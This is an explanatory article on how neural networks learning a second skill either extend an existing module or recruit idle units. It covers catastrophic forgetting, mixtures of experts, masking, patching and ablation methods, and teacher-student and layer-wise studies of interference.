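# When neural networks build a fresh module for a new skill instead of extending an existing one

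## What would it mean for a network to build a fresh module?

When an artificial neural network that already has one skill learns a second, training can alter the part of the network that does something similar or recruit a part that previously did very little. It might recruit a new part because the existing one has no room left, or because the existing one's function has become so intricate that any change would break it. Both explanations depend on what counts as a part, what counts as full, and what the training procedure can respond to.

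### Networks and training

The simplest useful network has three layers. Numbers enter at the first. Each unit in the middle layer, called a hidden unit, multiplies every input by a number of its own, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. The output layer then combines the values of the hidden units in much the same way. The multipliers are the weights, and the value that a unit produces for a given input is its activation. In symbols, hidden unit *j* computes

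h_j = φ(Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j),

where the x_i are the inputs, the w_ji are the weights, b_j is an adjustable offset (usually counted among the weights) and φ is the curve. Larger networks stack many such layers.

Training a network means reducing its loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the right answers over a set of examples, for instance as an average squared error. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces it: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the set of all weights, η is the step size and ∇L is the slope of the loss. It repeats this process, often many thousands of times.

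Gradient descent changes the weights by following the local slope, without planning ahead, so a network doesn't literally "choose" where to put a skill. A module is whatever arrangement of weights exists after many steps. For example, Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, trained a network with 16 adjustable parameters to add binary numbers. Two of the parameters matter only when both digits and the carried digit are all 1. Addition requires handling that case, but the training sums never produced it, so gradient descent had no slope to follow and the two parameters stayed roughly where they had started over 4,000 steps.

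### An adder that must learn to multiply

Suppose a network takes two numbers and a marker for the operation as inputs, and can already add correctly. Addition depends on 30 of the 100 units in its hidden layer, and the other 70 contribute almost nothing. The 30 units form a module, meaning a part of a network (a set of weights or units, or a subspace of activity) that carries out an identifiable function. The network now has to learn multiplication.

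The network might extend the 30-unit adder by changing its weights until the same units output a sum when the marker is "plus" and a product when it is "times". The units would then have to carry more information than before, because a sum doesn't determine a product. For example, 2 + 6 and 4 + 4 both equal 8, but 2 × 6 is 12 and 4 × 4 is 16.

The network may instead form a separate multiplier among the 70 idle units and leave the adder unchanged. The multiplier is then a fresh module, a part that did little before the new task and comes to perform the new function.

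A network could also build less by leaving the adder intact and adding a small part that works on its output. Since ab = ½[(a + b)² − a² − b²], a part that can square numbers needs only the adder's sum and the two original inputs to compute the product.

Reuse means serving a new task with a module that already serves another, whether or not the module changes. The extended adder and the adder with a small part on top are both examples. Extension is the kind of reuse in which the existing module changes to serve the new task as well as the old one. Artificial networks can also reuse modules with little change. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a network that learned several tasks, including recalling something and making a go/no-go decision, by breaking them into patterns of computation and recombining those patterns for each task.

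*A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, by Jacobs and Jordan, describes a similar set of possible outcomes for a system with three separate sub-networks and two visual tasks, naming an object and locating it. One sub-network might learn both tasks, two large ones might learn one task each, or a large one might name objects while the smallest, which had no hidden units, located them. The last outcome occurred in every simulation. *Grokking modularity*, a blog post by algon33, is closer to the arithmetic case. It proposes an experiment to test whether a network that learns addition and then multiplication would keep two copies of the shared machinery, merge them, or let one absorb the other, but it reports no results.

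Real networks seldom divide as neatly as 30 units and 70. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, most neurons in ordinary dense networks seem to perform many different functions, so a single neuron is usually not a module and may well belong to several. Researchers look for the boundaries between modules by removing or overwriting units, which is called ablation, and checking which skills get worse.

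Some definitions require more than an identifiable function. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) defines a module as a part that has one purpose and that the system reuses consistently for that purpose. The survey cites evidence that ordinary networks develop specialised clusters of neurons, but also a 2021 result by Csordás and colleagues that a network tends not to reuse a given sub-network when a similar sub-task comes up. A network can therefore have specialised parts without reusing them consistently, and it may hold two parts that do the same job.

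### Interference, and the early case for modules

Interference is a loss of performance on one task caused by learning another with the same weights. Transfer occurs when what a network learned on one task helps it learn another faster or better. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) calls it forward transfer when training on the current task helps later tasks and backward transfer when it helps earlier ones.

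For a small step the two have a common formula. If the network takes one step on multiplication, its loss on addition changes by roughly

ΔL_add ≈ −η ∇L_add · ∇L_mult.

A training step on the new skill also helps addition if the slopes of the two losses point in broadly the same direction, and hurts it if they oppose each other. If the network already adds perfectly, the slope of the addition loss is zero, and the damage depends on how sharply that loss curves upward around the current weights.

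McCloskey and Cohen also used arithmetic in 1989 to show how bad the damage can get, in an experiment recounted in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They trained a network on the 17 "ones" facts, 1 + 1 through 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9, until it got them all right, and then trained it on the "twos". Within one to five learning trials, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by 15 trials it was zero. People also forget, but they do so gradually. McCloskey and Cohen, and independently Ratcliff, traced the problem to the single set of shared weights that also allowed these networks to generalise.

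Sharing weights is not enough by itself to cause this interference. When Ruiz-Garcia ran the same two sets of sums through the 16-parameter network, the loss on the ones kept falling while the network trained on the twos. That network has the layout of binary addition built in, so the result does not carry over to ordinary networks. But it suggests that interference depends on whether the shared weights hold a rule that covers both tasks or a table of memorised answers.

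One early remedy was to keep new learning away from old units. French describes CALM, a system that responded to new input by searching mostly among uncommitted nodes. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) presents another remedy, a system of many small networks ("experts") and a gating network that selects which expert handles each case. If the answer is wrong, training mainly changes the weights of the expert responsible and leaves experts that handle quite different cases unchanged.

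Jacobs and colleagues found that, on a task of telling four vowels apart, a mixture of four experts reached the same final accuracy as a single network with six hidden units, but needed only 1,124 passes through the data on average, compared with 2,209. In every simulation with four or eight experts, all but two or three of the experts ended up with practically no share of the work.

Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, extended the comparison to ten vowels. Given only the two main resonant frequencies of each sound, the mixture misclassified 13.9% of the training cases and the single network 21.8%. In at least one of their comparisons, the mixture started with about three times as many parameters. But extra hidden units would probably not have closed the gap, because they had tried single networks of several sizes and kept the smallest that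 came near the best performance. This is some evidence against treating interference as only a lack of space.

In all of these experiments, the designers supplied the separate experts and the gate. The results are evidence that separation can help, but they don't show whether an ordinary network, with no built-in divisions, would separate its skills without being designed to.

### The capacity claim and the complexity claim

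Neither explanation seems to have a standard statement. The closest is the principle in Pfeiffer and colleagues' survey that similar functions should share a module and distinct functions should have separate ones. This principle covers how similar the tasks are but not how full or intricate the existing module has become.

The capacity claim is that a new skill goes to a fresh module because the existing one is full. An experimenter can test this on the adder by keeping the network and the new task fixed and varying only the load: two-digit sums, then three-digit sums, then subtraction as well. If the claim is right, the formerly idle units should take a growing share of multiplication as the load rises, and a shrinking share if the experimenter enlarges the adder. A fresh multiplier that formed beside an adder with spare capacity would count against the claim. To check for spare capacity,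 the experimenter can freeze the 70 idle units and train only the other 30 on both operations. If those 30 reach full accuracy on both, the adder was not full.

The complexity claim is that a new skill goes to a fresh module because the existing function has become hard to change without damage. A test should compare two adders of the same size and with the same spare room, one that uses a compact rule and one that uses a patchwork of special cases. If the claim is right, training should leave the patchwork alone more often, and small changes to its weights should reduce accuracy on addition more. If training extends the patchwork just as readily, or fresh multipliers appear just as often beside the compact adder, that would count against the claim. French describes "weight cliffs", regions where a small change in the weights wrecks earlier learning, and a module surrounded by cliffs would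 fit the claim well. But French presents them as a general hazard of these networks, not as something that grows with the complexity of a function.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a network leaves an old module alone because it is intricate or because it is full. A patchwork of special cases usually takes up more units than a compact rule, so intricate modules also tend to be full, and finding that large old modules get left alone supports both explanations equally. Both could also be wrong, since the network might learn multiplication in the idle units only because the gradient happened to be steeper there at the start.

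### Module capacity and network capacity

"Full" can describe one module or the whole network. Module capacity is how much one existing module can represent or compute before its functions degrade one another. Network capacity is the same measure for the entire network, including its unused parts. The adder's 30 units may be full while 70% of the hidden layer is unused. The capacity claim requires this combination of a full module and spare network capacity.

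If the hidden layer had only those 30 units, the adder would be as full as before, but no fresh module could form. Multiplication would have to share the 30 units or displace addition. A shortage of capacity inside the module therefore favours separation only if the network has spare units elsewhere. When the whole network is short of capacity, sharing is favoured instead. Experiments that vary only a network's width can change the capacity of both the module and the network, so finding that small networks share more would not refute the capacity claim.

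Neither capacity is easy to measure. An informal LessWrong post, *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, assigns each circuit in a network a complexity, and in its simplest case each memorised yes-or-no answer takes one bit. This method suits facts with no pattern, but sums follow a rule. An adder that memorised its sums may have no capacity left, while one that learned the rule might use very little of its capacity on the same sums.

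### Three settings for training

Pfeiffer and colleagues distinguish modules trained jointly with the rest of the network, modules added one at a time as tasks arrive, and modules added to a large pretrained model. What it means to build a fresh module differs somewhat between these settings, even when nobody adds a module by hand.

In joint training, the network trains on a mix of sums and products from the start. The loss covers both, so a step that harms addition raises the loss, and later steps counteract the harm. No module exists at the beginning, so the question is whether the two skills separate as they form. Tasks often conflict in joint training too. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe a "curse of multilinguality" in models trained on very many languages, where the gradients from different languages conflict.

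In sequential training, the network stops seeing addition problems when it starts on multiplication. Sodhani and colleagues list four possible results: the model learns the new task but gets worse at the old ones, keeps the old ones but fails to learn the new one, manages both, or manages neither. Whether it extended an existing module or built a fresh one is a question only when it manages both.

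This setting is also a problem for the complexity claim. Once the sums are removed from training, the loss contains no term for addition, so a step that ruins the adder does not increase the loss. The risk of damage therefore cannot keep multiplication from overwriting the adder unless training also protects addition, for example with a few old examples or a penalty on changing old weights. The outcome can also depend on the architecture. In the linear networks of *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024), gradient descent also adjusts a layer of gates, which can retrieve or combine existing representations to solve new tasks. These networks do better when trained on long blocks of one task than on interleaved tasks.

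Fine-tuning means further training of a large model that has already learned from a vast range of data. Engineers often freeze the original weights and train a small added module, in which case the new module is their choice rather than a result of training. If they leave all the weights free to change, fine-tuning is sequential training that puts an enormous number of earlier skills at risk. It is also hard to know what is new. A language model has almost certainly seen multiplication before anyone fine-tunes it on multiplication, so a part that looks fresh may already have been doing a weaker version of the same job.

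Prior training can also reduce interference. French reports that McRae and Hetherington found that, in highly regular domains, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer suffered catastrophic interference from later learning, because the new examples closely resembled the old ones. A large model is first trained on a far broader sample than theirs, which is some reason to expect more reuse in fine-tuning than in small networks trained from scratch.

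## How can reuse be told apart from a fresh module?

To tell whether a network extended its adder or built a separate multiplier, an experimenter has to find out which parts each skill depends on and whether those parts did anything before training on multiplication began. Most methods address only the first question, and only after training has finished.

### Masking the weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, devised a way to find the weights that a trained network needs for one task. On a network that can both add and multiply, it works as follows:

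1. Train the network on both operations until it is nearly perfect, then freeze every weight.
2. Give each weight a switch that either keeps it or sets it to zero. Each switch starts with a 90% chance of keeping its weight.
3. Train only those chances, using addition problems alone, and add a penalty for keeping weights.
4. Keep every weight whose chance ends above 50%. These weights form the mask for addition.
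5. Return to the frozen network and repeat steps 2 to 4 with multiplication.

In symbols, step 3 minimises L_add + α Σ_i l_i, where l_i is an adjustable number for weight i, 1/(1 + e^(−l_i)) is the chance of keeping that weight, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Each switch either keeps a weight unchanged or removes it, because a mask that could also scale the weights might turn the frozen network into something new. The method masks weights rather than units because two tasks can use the same unit but different weights, in which case the unit does little more than pass signals along.

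The experimenter then runs the network with the addition mask on both tasks. If it still adds but can no longer multiply, multiplication needs weights that addition doesn't. Inverting the mask removes exactly the weights that addition needs. If the network can now multiply but not add, the two skills use separate weights, since removing any shared weights would harm both.

Csordás and colleagues used masks to look for two properties. A network specialises if it uses different modules for very different functions, and it reuses modules if it performs the same function with the same module each time. Their networks tended to specialise but not to reuse modules, both on arithmetic and on a sequence of image tasks.

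They also applied masks to networks that sort photographs into ten classes. They trained one mask on all ten classes and then ten more, each with one class left out. In a small network, leaving out a class reduced accuracy on that class by 40 to 60%, and in a much deeper network the drop reached almost 100%. Accuracy on the other classes barely changed. Each class therefore depended heavily on weights that no other class needed, although researchers generally think these networks rely on shared features.

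A mask could create a skill instead of finding one, because other researchers had shown that masking alone can make an untrained network perform simple tasks. To check, Csordás and colleagues masked about half of a trained network and left the other half whole. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, so the masked half was still producing signals that the other half could use. They also edited a network so that two tasks had to run through the same hidden layers, and the masks correctly showed almost complete sharing. When they trained the same mask twice, the two versions shared about 93% of their weights.

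The experimenter has to know which task to look for before training a mask. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, avoid this requirement by pruning. They repeatedly remove the least useful units and then the weakest connections, retrain after each cut, and group the surviving units by what they connect to. One of their tasks had two pairs of outputs that depended on separate pairs of inputs. Ordinary networks with two or three hidden layers showed no clear separation between the pairs, but pruned networks did. However, pruning changes what the network learns, so modules in a pruned network are weak evidence about how skills would have been arranged in an ordinary one.

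### Measuring overlap

Two scores measure how much two masks overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) is the number in both divided by the size of the smaller mask. Suppose addition uses 400 weights, multiplication uses 1,000, and they share 300. The union contains 1,100 weights, so the IoU is 300/1,100, or 0.27, while the IoMin is 300/400, or 0.75.

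The difference between IoMin and IoU matters when one task uses more weights than the other. If the network multiplies by adding new weights to an intact adder, all 400 addition weights may also belong to the multiplication mask. The IoMin is then 1, which correctly indicates that multiplication reuses the whole adder, but the IoU is only 0.40.

Some overlap also arises by chance. In a network of 2,000 weights, random sets of 400 and 1,000 weights would share about 200, so an overlap of 300 would be 1.5 times the chance level. In a network of 10,000 weights, random sets of the same sizes would share only about 40, so an overlap of 300 would be more than seven times the chance level.

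### Patching and ablation

In large language models, researchers usually estimate how much each component contributes to an answer. In activation patching, they run the model on "2 + 6", replace one component's activation with the value it had on "2 + 5", and measure how far the score for the right answer changes. If the activation is a, the replacement is a + δ and the score is M, the effect is

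Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

This is exact, but it takes a separate run for every component and every prompt. Attribution patching replaces the exact effect with a linear estimate, Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ, and one backward pass produces the estimates for all components.

Attribution patching's estimate can be badly wrong when the score M is a nonlinear function of the activation a. If M(a) = a² and the patch moves a from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 0 is zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways attribution patching can miss components that matter. If two tasks share a missed component, reuse will look like the use of separate modules.

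How well the estimate works varies between models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27). *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error in GPT-2, an early language model, to four components, so a few exact runs could correct most of it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in one robot-control model (r = 0.09). A common improvement averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. In the a² example, the average slope is 1, which gives the exact effect.

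Researchers then keep the highest-scoring components or connections, call them the task's circuit, and compare circuits by IoU. The result depends on how many they keep. If two tasks share their 100 most important connections and no others, their IoU is 1 when each circuit contains 100 connections and about 0.05 when each contains 1,000. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) uses three cut-offs to guard against this: the top 2.5% of connections, the top 5%, and the smallest set that reproduces most of the model's performance.

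The scoring method can matter even more than the cut-off. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two attribution methods to find circuits for the same task, and the IoU between those circuits was only 0.23. When one of those methods was used on two different tasks, the circuits had an IoU of 0.56. An overlap score therefore means little without a comparison from the same method. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) splits a single task's examples in half, finds a circuit for each half and uses the overlap between them as a baseline.

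Even a reliable overlap score doesn't show that one task's circuit can perform another task. Kisako and colleagues test this directly by running the model on task A with only task B's circuit intact and feeding everything outside that circuit activations from an altered version of the same problem. The resulting score is near 1 if B's circuit performs A about as well as the whole model, and near 0 if it contributes almost nothing. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), the circuits for three similar operations (reverse, swap and shift) overlapped more than most pairs (IoU 0.36 to 0.42), but they did worse than other circuits when run on each other's tasks.

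### Double dissociation

Ablation tests directly whether a skill depends on a part. In the network from the earlier example, the three ways of learning to multiply would produce different patterns of damage:

| What training built | Remove the 30 old units | Remove the units that only multiplication uses |
|---|---|---|
| Extended adder | Both skills fail | There are none to remove |
| Adder with a small part on top | Both skills fail | Only multiplication fails |
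| Separate multiplier | Only addition fails | Only multiplication fails |

The bottom row is a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only addition and removing another harms only multiplication. A lesion that harms multiplication but spares addition is weaker evidence of separate modules, because multiplication may simply be the harder task, and losing any units would harm the harder task first. Removing units also reduces the network's capacity, so Li and Subramani compare each ablation with removing a random set of units of the same size and type.

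A double dissociation is also stronger evidence than selective activity, where some units respond mostly during one task, because a unit can be active during a task without affecting the answer. For example, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. One direction in the networks' activity tracked the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77) and another tracked colour (R² = 0.76), but removing either direction lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%.

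Two tasks can show a double dissociation and still share other parts. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, removing one cluster of units from a network harmed only the tasks that required a delayed response. In two of those tasks, the removal disrupted activity while the network was responding but not while the stimulus was present. The cluster performed one step that several tasks used, so the modules in that network matched steps better than whole tasks.

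### Modules that don't line up with units

Ablating units one group at a time can miss a module, because separate skills can use exactly the same units. Suppose a network has two hidden units, with values h₁ and h₂, and one skill depends on h₁ + h₂ while another depends on h₁ − h₂. Removing either unit damages both skills. But the sum and the difference are independent directions in the network's activity, so removing one direction leaves the other intact.

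Saha and colleagues define three nested levels of modularity on this basis:

- **Unit level:** the two functions use different units.
- **Orthogonal level:** the functions separate after a rotation of the activity, as in the example of the sum and the difference.
- **Linear level:** the functions separate after a more general reversible map, which can also stretch and skew the activity. This covers functions whose directions are not at right angles, such as h₁ and h₁ + h₂.

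One method learns a map Q at each level that turns the activity h into z = Qh, and divides z into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. Training pushes each block to contain enough information for its task. The method then runs the network, sets one block to zero at every time step, converts the activity back with Q⁻¹ and measures accuracy on both tasks.

Their score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative values counted as zero. For example, removing block A might lower accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B. If removing block B lowers it by 50 points on task B and 5 on task A, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A perfect double dissociation has a score close to 1.

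Saha and colleagues applied this to their own version of the multitask networks that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019. These are recurrent networks, which feed the values of their hidden units back in at the next time step. In this version, a single network of 256 units learns 11 short tasks with the training examples mixed together. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that have no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

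For each unit, Yang and colleagues' measure compares how much its activity varies during the two tasks:

(Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B).

A value near 1 or −1 means that almost all of the unit's variation occurs during one task. Among softplus units, whose output never goes below zero and has no upper limit, 74% scored above 0.5 or below −0.5. Among tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, only 30% did. Yang and colleagues had concluded from this that tanh networks lack modular structure.

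By the ablation scores, however, the tanh network's skills were partly separate, though less so than the softplus network's. The softplus network scored 0.59 at the unit level, 0.73 after a rotation and 0.70 after a general linear map. The tanh network scored 0.00 at the unit level, and searching for a better way to assign its units to the two tasks raised that only to 0.08. But it scored 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map. No division of its units would have revealed much of that separation.

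Because a flexible enough map could separate any two skills, Saha and colleagues compared their learned maps with controls on the motion and colour networks. The learned maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Pairs of tasks that share their main computation also stayed below 0.06 in both softplus and tanh networks, even with the most favourable settings. This is good evidence that the method finds separation that already exists. Their results for image and language models are less direct because they tested what information each block contained and did not measure the effect of ablation on behaviour.

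A finding of "no separate module" applies only to the level the experimenter inspected, and inspecting only large pieces can hide modules. When Li and Subramani looked at the large building blocks of language models, removing another task's circuit harmed performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

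This also complicates the idea of a fresh module. Multiplication might use the adder's 30 units but occupy a direction in their activity that addition never used. We would then conclude that the network had extended its adder if we counted units, but that it had built a fresh module if we analyzed directions. The number of idle units would also be a poor measure of how much room the network had left for new skills.

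### Before and after the new skill

The amount of sharing measured with masks depends on the penalty α. If α is too low, the mask keeps weights the task doesn't need, and two skills appear to share more than they do. If α is too high, the mask discards weights the task does need. Csordás and colleagues raise α until accuracy on the full task starts to fall, then lower it slightly. They also found that measured sharing changes with network size, so overlap scores from networks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

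A more basic problem is that different training histories can produce the same final arrangement. Suppose a finished network shows a perfect double dissociation between addition and multiplication. Multiplication may have formed in idle units, started in the units used for addition and moved out later, or taken over those units after addition moved elsewhere. The network built a fresh module from the start only in the first case.

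Checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training, can distinguish reuse from a fresh module. Suppose a network that can add is then trained to multiply. The experimenter finds the units that do multiplication in the finished network and removes the same units from the checkpoint saved just before multiplication training began. If that copy still adds as well as before and keeps its other skills, the multiplication units are a fresh module. Repeating the test on later checkpoints shows when multiplication came to depend on those units. For modules that are directions in activity, the experimenter should apply the same map to every checkpoint, because fitting a new map each time could make a stable module appear to move.

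There is little evidence of this kind so far. Saha and colleagues leave open how their subspaces change during training. Li and Subramani followed the language model OLMo-2-1B through pretraining and measured how often the same parts recurred across examples of one task. This consistency peaked within the first 32 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text and then declined, a change they could not have seen from the final model alone. They also ran ablations on the checkpoints, but the results were hard to interpret because ablation can only locate a skill the network already has, and the model's accuracy was close to chance for most of training.

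Even a complete series of checkpoints can't show why a fresh module formed, since the adder could have stayed unchanged while a multiplier formed beside it either because it had no spare capacity or because it was too intricate to extend easily. But an experimenter can run the earlier test for spare capacity on the original adder by resuming from the checkpoint where multiplication training began, with the idle units frozen.

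## Which units does gradient descent change when a new task arrives?

A network that has learned addition may learn multiplication outside the units that add, even if those units have room for it. When every weight can change, where multiplication forms depends on how quickly each part of the network learns, and parts already in use often learn faster than idle ones.

### Two paths to one output

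In an example small enough to solve by hand, a network has an old path and a fresh path from input to output. Each path has two weights in a row, a and b, so its strength is their product, w = ab. The old task's output is the old path's strength, w₁, and the new task's output is the sum of both paths' strengths, w₁ + w₂.

Training on the old task has left a = b = 1 on the old path, so w₁ = 1, the right answer to that task. On the fresh path, a = b = 0.1, so w₂ = 0.01. The right answer to the new task is 2, but the network currently outputs 1.01.

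Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b times the error, and b in proportion to a times the error. Each path's strength therefore changes at the rate

dw/dt = (a² + b²) × error.

That is 2 × error for the old path and 0.02 × error for the fresh one, so the old path receives 2/2.02, or about 99%, of the first change.

If training now contains only the new task, the old path keeps receiving 99% of the change until the error is gone, which leaves w₁ at about 1.98 and w₂ at about 0.02. The network has learned the new task, but its output on the old task has almost doubled.

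If examples of the old task stay in training in equal numbers, w₁ still rises first, to nearly 1.5, where the old task's error pushes it down as hard as the new task's error pushes it up. The new output is still about 0.5 too low, so the fresh path keeps growing and w₁ falls until training ends with both w₁ and w₂ at 1. The fresh path then accounts for the whole difference between the two tasks, even though it received only 1% of the first change. The network would therefore look like it was reusing the existing path early in training, but like it had built a fresh module by the end.

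So strong existing paths learn first, and pressure to preserve the old task then moves the new skill elsewhere. The old path is full by the freezing test, because with the fresh path frozen near zero, w₁ would have to equal 1 and 2 at once. But the old path is just as full when the old examples are missing, and almost all of the new skill then goes into it. The capacity claim, like the complexity claim, can therefore hold in sequential training only if something still protects the old task.

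The fresh path must also start with some strength. If both its weights started at zero, its rate of change would be zero and it would never grow, however large the error.

### One student, two teachers

Both paths in the illustration respond to the same input in the same way, so the old path is useful for the new task from the start. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) varied how useful the old part was. It used a teacher-student design, in which a fixed network with random weights (the teacher) labels random inputs and a second network (the student) learns to reproduce the labels. The experimenter therefore knows exactly what the student has to learn and can set how similar two tasks are by choosing the teachers' weights.

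In the simplest case, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, so the student can match both teachers perfectly by using one unit for each. It learns from the first teacher, then only from the second. The two tasks share the student's incoming weights but have separate output weights. Training on the second task doesn't change the first task's output weights, so any forgetting must come from changes to the shared incoming weights.

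Similarity is the overlap between the teachers' incoming weights,

V = (1/D) w_y · w_z,

where w_y and w_z are the weights of the first and second teachers and D is the number of inputs. V is 1 if the weights are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For very large D, Lee and colleagues could calculate the student's average path through training from a set of equations, as well as simulating it.

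After the first task, one student unit matched the first teacher almost exactly and the other was nearly inactive. How the units changed on the second task depended on V, the similarity between the two teachers. When the teachers were at right angles, the occupied unit moved slightly and then returned, while the idle unit came to match the second teacher, which is the simplest form of a fresh module. When the teachers were identical, the student kept using the occupied unit and the idle one stayed largely inactive. At intermediate similarity, both units changed, the student split the second task between them, and it forgot the most about the first task.

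Lee and colleagues explain the peak by a trade-off between re-using a unit and activating a new one. Just after the switch, the more similar the teachers were, the faster the occupied unit moved and the more slowly the idle unit moved. But moving the occupied unit did less damage when the teachers were more similar, because a unit that has turned towards a similar teacher still gives roughly the right answers for the old one. As a simplified illustration, suppose the tendency to re-use the unit is V and the damage from doing so is 1 − V. Their product, V(1 − V), is zero at V = 0 and V = 1 and largest at V = ½.

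The equations also suggest why a strong unit doesn't take over the new task when the teachers are at right angles. Its output is then unrelated to the new answers and only adds noise, so training shrinks the output weight that connects it to the new task. The gradient on its incoming weights shrinks too. An existing unit learns first only if its output is correlated with the new answers.

This experiment also tests the capacity claim fairly cleanly. One unit can point in only one direction, so the occupied unit is full for every V below 1, and the student always has exactly one spare unit. Training barely changed the occupied unit at V = 0 but altered it at intermediate values. Neither module capacity nor network capacity differed between those cases, so similarity must account for the difference.

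Lee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a network with eight hidden units that learned to distinguish two kinds of clothing image from Fashion-MNIST. For the second task, they blended those images with images of two other kinds, in varying proportions. They measured each unit's importance by ablation. One or two units dominated after the first task, and those units mattered more to the second task when the tasks were more similar. The trend held on average over 200 runs, but individual runs varied widely. The blended tasks differ in their inputs as well as their answers, so similarity is less precisely defined here than in the teacher-student design.

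The explanation depends on a network concentrating its first task in a few units and leaving others idle. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in every variation of the teacher-student design they checked, but they expect the explanation, at least in its current form, to fail for networks that spread a task across all their units.

### Adding pressure to preserve the old task

Lee and colleagues also tested two ways of protecting the first task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving weights that the old task depends on. The loss becomes

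L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where θ*_i is the value of weight i after the first task, F_i estimates how sensitive the old task is to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising λ pushed learning towards the idle unit. The more similar the teachers were, the larger λ had to be, because there was a stronger pull towards re-use to overcome. At the highest setting the penalty acted much like freezing the occupied unit, and the student learned the second task almost as if from scratch.

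The other method, replay, mixes old examples into the new training. It worked far better than EWC when the teachers were at right angles or identical. It did worse at intermediate similarity, even when every new example came with an old one. Lee and colleagues then reset the student's weights to random values at the switch and trained it on both teachers. At intermediate similarity, this student did better on both tasks than one trained with replay from its existing weights. They call the effect catastrophic slowing.

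That result qualifies the two-path illustration. Keeping the old task in training may make a separated solution the best one, but the network still has to reach it from its current weights. A partly useful existing unit can make that slower than starting with no existing skill.

### Which layers change

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that networks forget most when the two tasks are moderately similar, and examined where in a deep network the changes occur. They trained three common types of image classifier on two tasks in sequence, such as five classes of photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset followed by the other five.

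After training the network on the first task, they froze the layers nearest the input and trained only the rest on the second. Accuracy on the second task barely fell, so the frozen layers already supplied features that both tasks could use. They then let every layer train and compared how each one represented the first task's images before and after training on the second. The lower layers changed little, while the higher layers changed considerably. Restoring the higher layers' old weights recovered much of the lost performance, which shows that most of the forgetting happened there.

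For each layer, Ramasesh and colleagues also found the main directions of activity on each task and measured how much the two sets overlapped. After the network had learned the second task, images from the first task produced activity in the higher layers that was closer to the second task's directions than to the first task's original ones. The network had reused the lower layers and overwritten the higher ones, rather than extending its old module or building a fresh one beside it. Reuse may therefore differ from layer to layer within one network.

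Replay and EWC both kept the higher layers more stable. With replay, the two tasks ended up in nearly separate directions in the highest layers, much as the two-path illustration would predict, but with EWC they continued to share directions. This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' finding that EWC pushes learning towards idle units. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues counted units in a student network that had an idle unit available, while Ramasesh and colleagues measured directions in much larger networks. The two measures can give conflicting results even for a single network, as they did for the tanh networks in Saha and colleagues' study. It is therefore still unclear whether a penalty on changing old weights promotes fresh modules.

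Similarity between tasks can reduce forgetting or increase it. A network that learned to tell ships from trucks forgot less when it next learned planes and cars than when it learned cats and horses. But when the first task was to distinguish deer, dogs, ships and trucks, learning planes and cars did more damage to ships and trucks than to the animals. Ramasesh and colleagues attribute this to how each network represents the images. The first network never had to distinguish animals from objects, so it represented them in much the same way. The second network had learned to separate them, so a later task with objects left its representation of animals mostly unchanged.

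They express this with a simplified model in which training on the second task changes only the final layer. One training step changes the output for an old image x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ_x′ Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′),

where the sum runs over the new images x′, and Θ(x, x′) is the overlap between the network's features for the old and new images. If the features don't overlap, nothing changes for the old image. If the tasks are nearly the same, the network already answers the new one well, so ∂L/∂f is small and again little changes. Forgetting needs both overlap and error.

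In experiments that blended the images of two tasks to vary their similarity, forgetting was worst when the first task made up 10 to 20% of the mixture. The evidence is weaker on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. A network trained on both animals and artefacts, then on new animals, lost 17.5 percentage points on the old animals and 15.3 on the artefacts. That difference is in the expected direction but within the error margins.

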